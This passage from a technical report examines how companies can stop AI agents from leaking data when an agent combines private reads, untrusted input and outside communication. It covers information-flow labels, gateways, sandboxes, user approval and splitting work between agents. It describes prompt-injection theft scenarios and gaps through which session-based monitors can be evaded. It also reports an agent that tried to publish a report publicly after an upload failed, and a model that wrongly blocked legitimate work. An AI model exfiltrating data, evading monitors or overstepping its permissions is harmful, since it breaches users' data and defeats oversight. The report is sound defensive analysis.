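(*R*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ, min(*t*₀, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)).

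Each action can remove readers but never add any, and a single untrusted item permanently lowers the trust level. If a customer is allowed to read 90% of the company's documents and the assistant opens 20 at random, the chance that it is still allowed to write to that customer is only about 12%.

Storage spreads the restriction from one session to the next. Suppose every session reads and updates the same notes file. Once a session with both marks has written to it, every later session that opens the file gets both marks and can't send outside mail. In Flowsh, just listing a folder can have this effect, because file names could also carry a message and the folder has one label for all of them.

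Researchers call this *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents that never forget. Each task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data, and the researchers counted how many calls involved a sensitive label. They varied how the agents were connected:

- If every message went through a central agent, that agent picked up the label and passed it on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, this made about 5% more of the calls sensitive than direct links did.
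- Spreading the work over more agents reduced the share of sensitive calls, because each agent had read less. But the company would have to monitor more links. Connecting every agent to every other takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty.
- Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped.

Labels spread even in the best arrangement, which had a direct link wherever the task needed one and no others. The simulation used random tasks and no language model, and it counted labels rather than blocked work, so its percentages wouldn't carry over to a real company. But the spread itself follows from the rule that labels never become less restrictive.

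The simplest solution is a deliberate reset. ChainCaps gave fewer false alarms when each task started with a new budget, but this is safe only if the new task can't reach anything the old one left behind. For the software company, a full reset would mean stopping any sub-agents still at work and clearing the context window, the memory and any notes, including everything useful in them.

The company could soften this by having an employee check a short summary and mark it as trusted, which works as long as the employee notices anything planted in it. It could also give the assistant two notebooks, one of them closed to any session that sends outside mail. If the assistant saved its ranking of the tickets in the closed notebook, it could use the ranking for internal work but not when writing to a customer.

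### Small disclosures that add up

Disclosures that the company allows individually can cause harm together. Suppose the assistant may tell outsiders the total value of the company's contracts, as long as each total covers at least five customers. Someone asks for the total for all six customers in Oslo, and the assistant answers €940,000. The next day they ask for the total for the five Oslo customers that aren't hospitals, and it answers €700,000. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the one hospital's contracts are worth €240,000.

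This is the *inference problem* that database designers have long faced. Each answer follows the rule, but together they reveal something the rule was meant to protect. If *v*₁ to *v*₆ are the six contracts, the attacker has simply worked out

(*v*₁ + … + *v*₆) − (*v*₁ + … + *v*₅) = *v*₆.

A database that keeps its past answers can check for this. Exact totals are linear equations, so before giving a new total, the database can test whether that total and the earlier ones would together determine any single value. This rule about combinations of answers needs a history for the same reason that a rule about combinations of capabilities does.

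The check is harder for an agent because it answers in free text, which rarely reduces to equations, and because the attacker may know things that aren't in the company's records. For example, if the other five customers compared their contracts, they could work out the hospital's from the first total alone.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes between what someone can deduce from one response and what they can deduce only by combining several. It finds that controls on individual steps are least effective against combinations. The responses can also come from different agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) split private facts among several agents so that no single agent could reveal a fact, and showed that an attacker who questioned them all could still work the facts out. Having each agent reason about what the questioner might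 be after reduced the leaks but made the agents less helpful. They stayed more helpful when they consulted one another before answering.

It is less clear that leaks build up steadily over a long conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) counted the protected facts that an observer could learn from 970 runs:

| Part of the run | New facts disclosed | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
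| Turn 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Turns 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| Turns 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| Turns 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| Turns 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

The paper concludes that there is no evidence of sustained accumulation, since most facts were disclosed by the third turn. This fairly describes the overall pattern, but the last ten turns still produced over a fifth of the disclosures, which a limit on only the start of a conversation would miss.

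A *cumulative limit* caps the total that an agent may disclose. It works well when the disclosures have a common unit, such as records or money, and one monitor counts them all. In the calendar experiment described earlier, a guard that tracked the running total kept every run within the user's limit. Counting is much less useful when the harm depends on which facts are combined, because a hundred unrelated totals might expose nobody, but two were enough to expose the hospital.

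*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its source, which would let a monitor add up different kinds of disclosures. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) measures the total more directly. It gives a language model everything an agent has recorded about a user and counts how many of 24 personal attributes the model can infer. A company could run a similar test on everything it has sent to one outsider, although a stronger model or an attacker who knew more might infer more.

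The company must also decide when the count resets. With a limit of five customer records a day, an attacker could collect 1,000 records in 200 days. A limit that never resets would prevent this, but it would eventually stop the assistant from answering legitimate questions too. If each outsider has a separate limit, an attacker can write under ten names and get ten times as many records. The company can prevent this by setting one limit on the data, shared by everyone who asks, but then one person can use it up for everyone else.

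## Who can enforce a rule on combinations, and at what cost?

To enforce the software company's rule, a program must detect when the assistant has read both a ticket and a private file, and block the email that follows. The company could put this check in the services that hold its data, or in a *gateway*, a program that passes tool calls from the assistant to those services. It could also put the check in the host program that runs the assistant, or use a *sandbox*, in which the operating system limits the files and network connections a program can use.

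| Place | What it receives during the theft | What it can block | How a call can miss it by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail service | The email and its token | Any email from the assistant | The assistant uses an employee's login, so its mail looks like the employee's |
| Gateway | All three tool calls, in order | The email, if it has recorded both reads | A tool has its own connection to the mail service |
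| Host program | The tool calls, the user's request and the whole context window | The email, or the read before it | A script or sub-agent sends mail directly |
| Sandbox | File and network activity on one computer | Any connection to the mail server | The mail tool runs on another computer |

### More information or more control

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six places to put an authorization check. It finds that a check close to the model has more information about the task than one close to the data, but is easier to bypass.

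In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address.

- A filter beside the model receives the proposed email, but doesn't know that the request came from the invitation unless another program supplies that fact.
- A wrapper around the mail tool can check the address, but can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted.
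- A gateway at the mail service receives a valid token and an outside address. Without more information, it must refuse all outside mail or let this email through.
- The program that coordinates the agent's steps can make the right decision if it records where each piece of text came from.
- Only the mail service can stop a call that goes around that program.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single place has both the information and the control needed to enforce a rule on combinations, so they recommend several layers of enforcement. Some layers can be simpler than others. If only the gateway holds a mail token, ordinary OAuth is enough to make the mail service refuse any call that goes around the gateway. The gateway then only has to keep the history of calls.

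This works only if the company finds every route to the mail service. In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) state this condition for their gateway, whose guarantee covers only the credentials, programs and network routes that a maintainer has listed. The gateway checks that the listed routes comply, but it doesn't search for unlisted ones.

A data service can enforce the whole rule by itself if it holds all three kinds of data, as GitHub does. When separate providers hold them, none has the full history needed to enforce it. A sandbox can stop a command that would wipe the disk, but it cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

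Surapani and colleagues also rated ten kinds of mechanism against seven requirements. The mechanisms did worst on *aggregation*, a version of the inference problem in which the agent itself combines permitted pieces of information. Eight did nothing about it, and the other two, information-flow control and records of data's origin, helped only partly. Nothing in the literature they reviewed limited an agent's deductions to what its task requires. A combination rule can keep such a deduction inside the company, but it can't hide it from an employee who shouldn't know it.

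### Controls in current products

Most of the controls that companies deployed in 2025 and 2026 keep no record of earlier calls:

| Control | What it restricts | Record it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Files and network access | None |
| Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | Outside communication | None |
| Agent Origin Sets in Chrome | The websites a browser agent can use | The session's list of sites |
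| Meta's internal guardrails | Dangerous actions on important systems | None |
| AWS's AgentCore gateway, with Cedar rules | Individual tool calls | None |
| The same gateway, with temporal rules | Tool calls, depending on earlier ones | The session's calls |

A coding sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. If it restricted only files, an agent following a planted instruction could still send out everything it is allowed to read. Restricting only the network would let the agent change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Blocking all network access prevents theft even when the agent reads both private code and strangers' text, but many coding tasks need to download something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability.

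Lockdown Mode also removes one of the three capabilities in advance, so it doesn't need a history. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to cached pages and switches off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. These restrictions are fixed rules, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. Willison (2026) welcomed the design. But the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a company's administrators can still allow apps that write to outside services. Users can also turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the remaining risks.

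Chrome's control allows more. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists for each session, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A separate check, which never receives untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be able to read the recipe site and fill a basket at a shop's site, but not open the user's bank's website.

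Within those lists, data from any readable site can go to any writable one. A single webmail site gives the agent all three capabilities. Chrome's agent is designed to ask the user before it sends messages or makes purchases. Its first version tracked only the writable list. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports that in early 2026, several browser agents kept sites separate only as well as they resisted prompt injection.

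Meta (2026) describes guardrails for agents that operate its infrastructure. Whether they allow an action depends on who is acting, how risky the action is and how important the affected system is. For example, an agent may delete a table of test data but not one of employee records. As described, the guardrails check each action separately, so they don't enforce Meta's Rule of Two. They also fail if an agent is set up without its own identity, or if another system acts on the agent's behalf and the action no longer appears to come from an agent.

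### A gateway with a memory

AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that checks each tool call against rules in Cedar, the policy language that keeps no history. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported on Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules about sequences of actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a Dogwood rule can depend on whether a call was made earlier in the session, how often it was made, or the total of some value, such as the amount paid.

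AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a healthcare agent that may read patient records and may contact outside services. Once the agent has read a record, the gateway refuses its outside calls for the rest of the session. This is Schneider's two-state monitor in a commercial product. The software company's rule against theft would need two conditions on sending mail, an earlier file read and an earlier ticket read, which is within AWS's limit of three conditions per policy.

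The gateway's record can still differ from what is in the assistant's context window:

- **A new session ID.** The calling application chooses the ID, and a new ID starts an empty history. If the application creates one for every request, the rule never takes effect.
- **A change of policy.** When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, the gateway ends the open sessions. AWS tells applications to recover by starting a new session. An application that does this automatically loses the record while the customer list is still in the context window.
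- **A long session.** A condition can look back at most 24 hours, but a session expires only after 24 hours without activity. An assistant that stayed active could read the customer list on Monday morning and mail it on Tuesday afternoon.
- **A boundary between systems.** The session follows an agent between AWS components only within one account and region. If the request passes through a company's own server on the way, that server must forward a special token.

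The company can avoid the first two problems if the host program issues the ID, keeps it out of the agent's control, and changes it only after clearing the context window. The host would also have to clear the window after a policy change. Even then, notes and memories can carry data into the new session.

### The cost of writing the rules

Someone has to work out which tools read private data, bring in untrusted content or send data out. MCP servers can attach *annotations* to their tools, such as one marking a tool as read-only. But each server declares its own annotations, so a malicious developer can mark a dangerous tool as harmless. Even an accurate annotation can be misleading, since a read-only tool that fetches web pages can still send data out.

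Surapani and colleagues add that a tool's description can become wrong when its developer changes the code. They recommend tying each rule to one version of the tool and rechecking it after every change. AWS can convert rules from ordinary language into Cedar, which saves some of the writing, but the company using it must still know what each tool does.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested how much a tool's description reveals. The researchers collected eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, which were real tools modified without changing their descriptions. Logical rules based on the descriptions alone rejected five of each, which is no better than chance. When the researchers also ran the tools and recorded their effects, the rules rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones, but restricted all eight harmless tools.

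The researchers then tested 20 scenarios in which an agent used tools for a specific task. Twelve involved a single call and eight involved several steps. With complete rules, the system made the right decision in all 20. They also tested a version written in ordinary Python code and removed some of its rules:

| Rules | Single calls judged correctly | Combinations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
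| Complete | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| No rules about combinations | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Also no exceptions or links between steps | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 |

In the second row, all four errors were dangerous workflows that the system allowed. A typical dangerous workflow uses one tool to read database records and another to update a project on GitHub. The task permits both, but together they could publish the records.

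The drop is expected, given the proof that a list of permissions can't forbid combinations. The perfect score with complete rules is weaker evidence, because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together. They also gave a language model the same facts about the tools without the detailed rules, and it judged only 15 of the 20 scenarios correctly. Four of its five errors blocked legitimate work.

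Running the rules added almost no overhead. Most of the effort went into deciding what they should cover, especially the exceptions. For example, collecting diagnostic data and uploading a report is an ordinary task, but it follows the same pattern as data theft. ChainCaps also depended on carefully written manifests.

Rules also interrupt the people who run into them. Meta measures this as the share of actions blocked and the share of sessions in which at least one guardrail triggers. The second can be much higher than the first. If a rule blocks 1% of actions at random, it will interrupt about 63% of 100-action sessions. When interruptions become too frequent, Meta replaces broad guardrails with narrower ones.

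### Asking a person

When a rule blocks something the task needs, the usual fallback is to ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, so they don't agree to everything.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that tested attention directly. In each of 1,053 coding sessions with paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

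Auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, screens actions with a classifier, which stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human review would have added little, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Together, the two would have stopped just under 90%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. But the commands were plainly dangerous. An email that sends the wrong file to a customer looks much more ordinary, so a reviewer might miss it even more often.

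User approval also fails in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had chosen to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. The study covered only reported problems, so it doesn't show how often approval fails.

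Fatigue is a likely cause, but not the only one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may also approve repeatedly because they are under pressure to deliver work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so some may be supervising it differently. In the related task of code review, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that as reviewers gained experience, their approval of AI-written changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they put less effort into comments. Their approval of changes written by people fell over the same period.

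A company should therefore ask users for approval rarely and explain why it is asking. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the action, the recipient, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. A combination rule suits this well because the prompt can wait until the assistant requests the third capability. The prompt could read, "This session has read a stranger's ticket and the customer list. Send this email to an outside address?" A user would be much more likely to notice the theft from this prompt than from a bare request to send mail.

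The approval must also apply to exactly what the user saw, because a compromised agent could change the recipient after the user agrees. Tong and colleagues' gateway prevents this by comparing the final request with the approved one. In one test, it blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. But when it required an exact match with a plan approved in advance, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed was 35 to 44 percentage points lower. Agents completed more tasks with a more flexible version, and there were no unsafe effects in the test.

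*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies permission. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices, with no attacker involved, in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a rule that covered only email would have missed it.

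### Dividing the work between agents

The software company could avoid most approvals by running three assistants, each with a different pair of scopes, as long as they couldn't exchange data.

Current platforms don't always make this division easy. Surapani and colleagues found that in Amazon Bedrock Agents, one agent calls another with permissions granted to a role, rather than a smaller set chosen for the task. They recommend that each agent pass on only part of its authority, and that the receiving agent apply its own policy before accepting the work.

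Some tasks need all three capabilities:

- Answering a stranger's support request using a private account record
- Arranging a meeting with someone outside the company using a private calendar
- Checking a supplier's invoice against a confidential contract and paying it
- Investigating a public bug report in private code and telling the reporter what was wrong

The company can still divide such a task if very little information has to pass between the agents. For a support request, one agent could read the message and choose one of 16 problem types. A fixed program would take the customer's identity from their login, not from the message. A second agent would receive the problem type and that customer's record, and write a reply. The mail service would send the reply only to the address in the record.

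The choice among 16 types carries at most four bits, which is too little to contain an instruction. An attacker could make the first agent choose the wrong type, but the reply would still contain only the customer's own information and go only to that customer. But the second agent never receives the customer's message, so it might explain how to reset a password to someone who has already tried. The company would also have to build a separate process for each kind of task and pass unusual requests to an employee.
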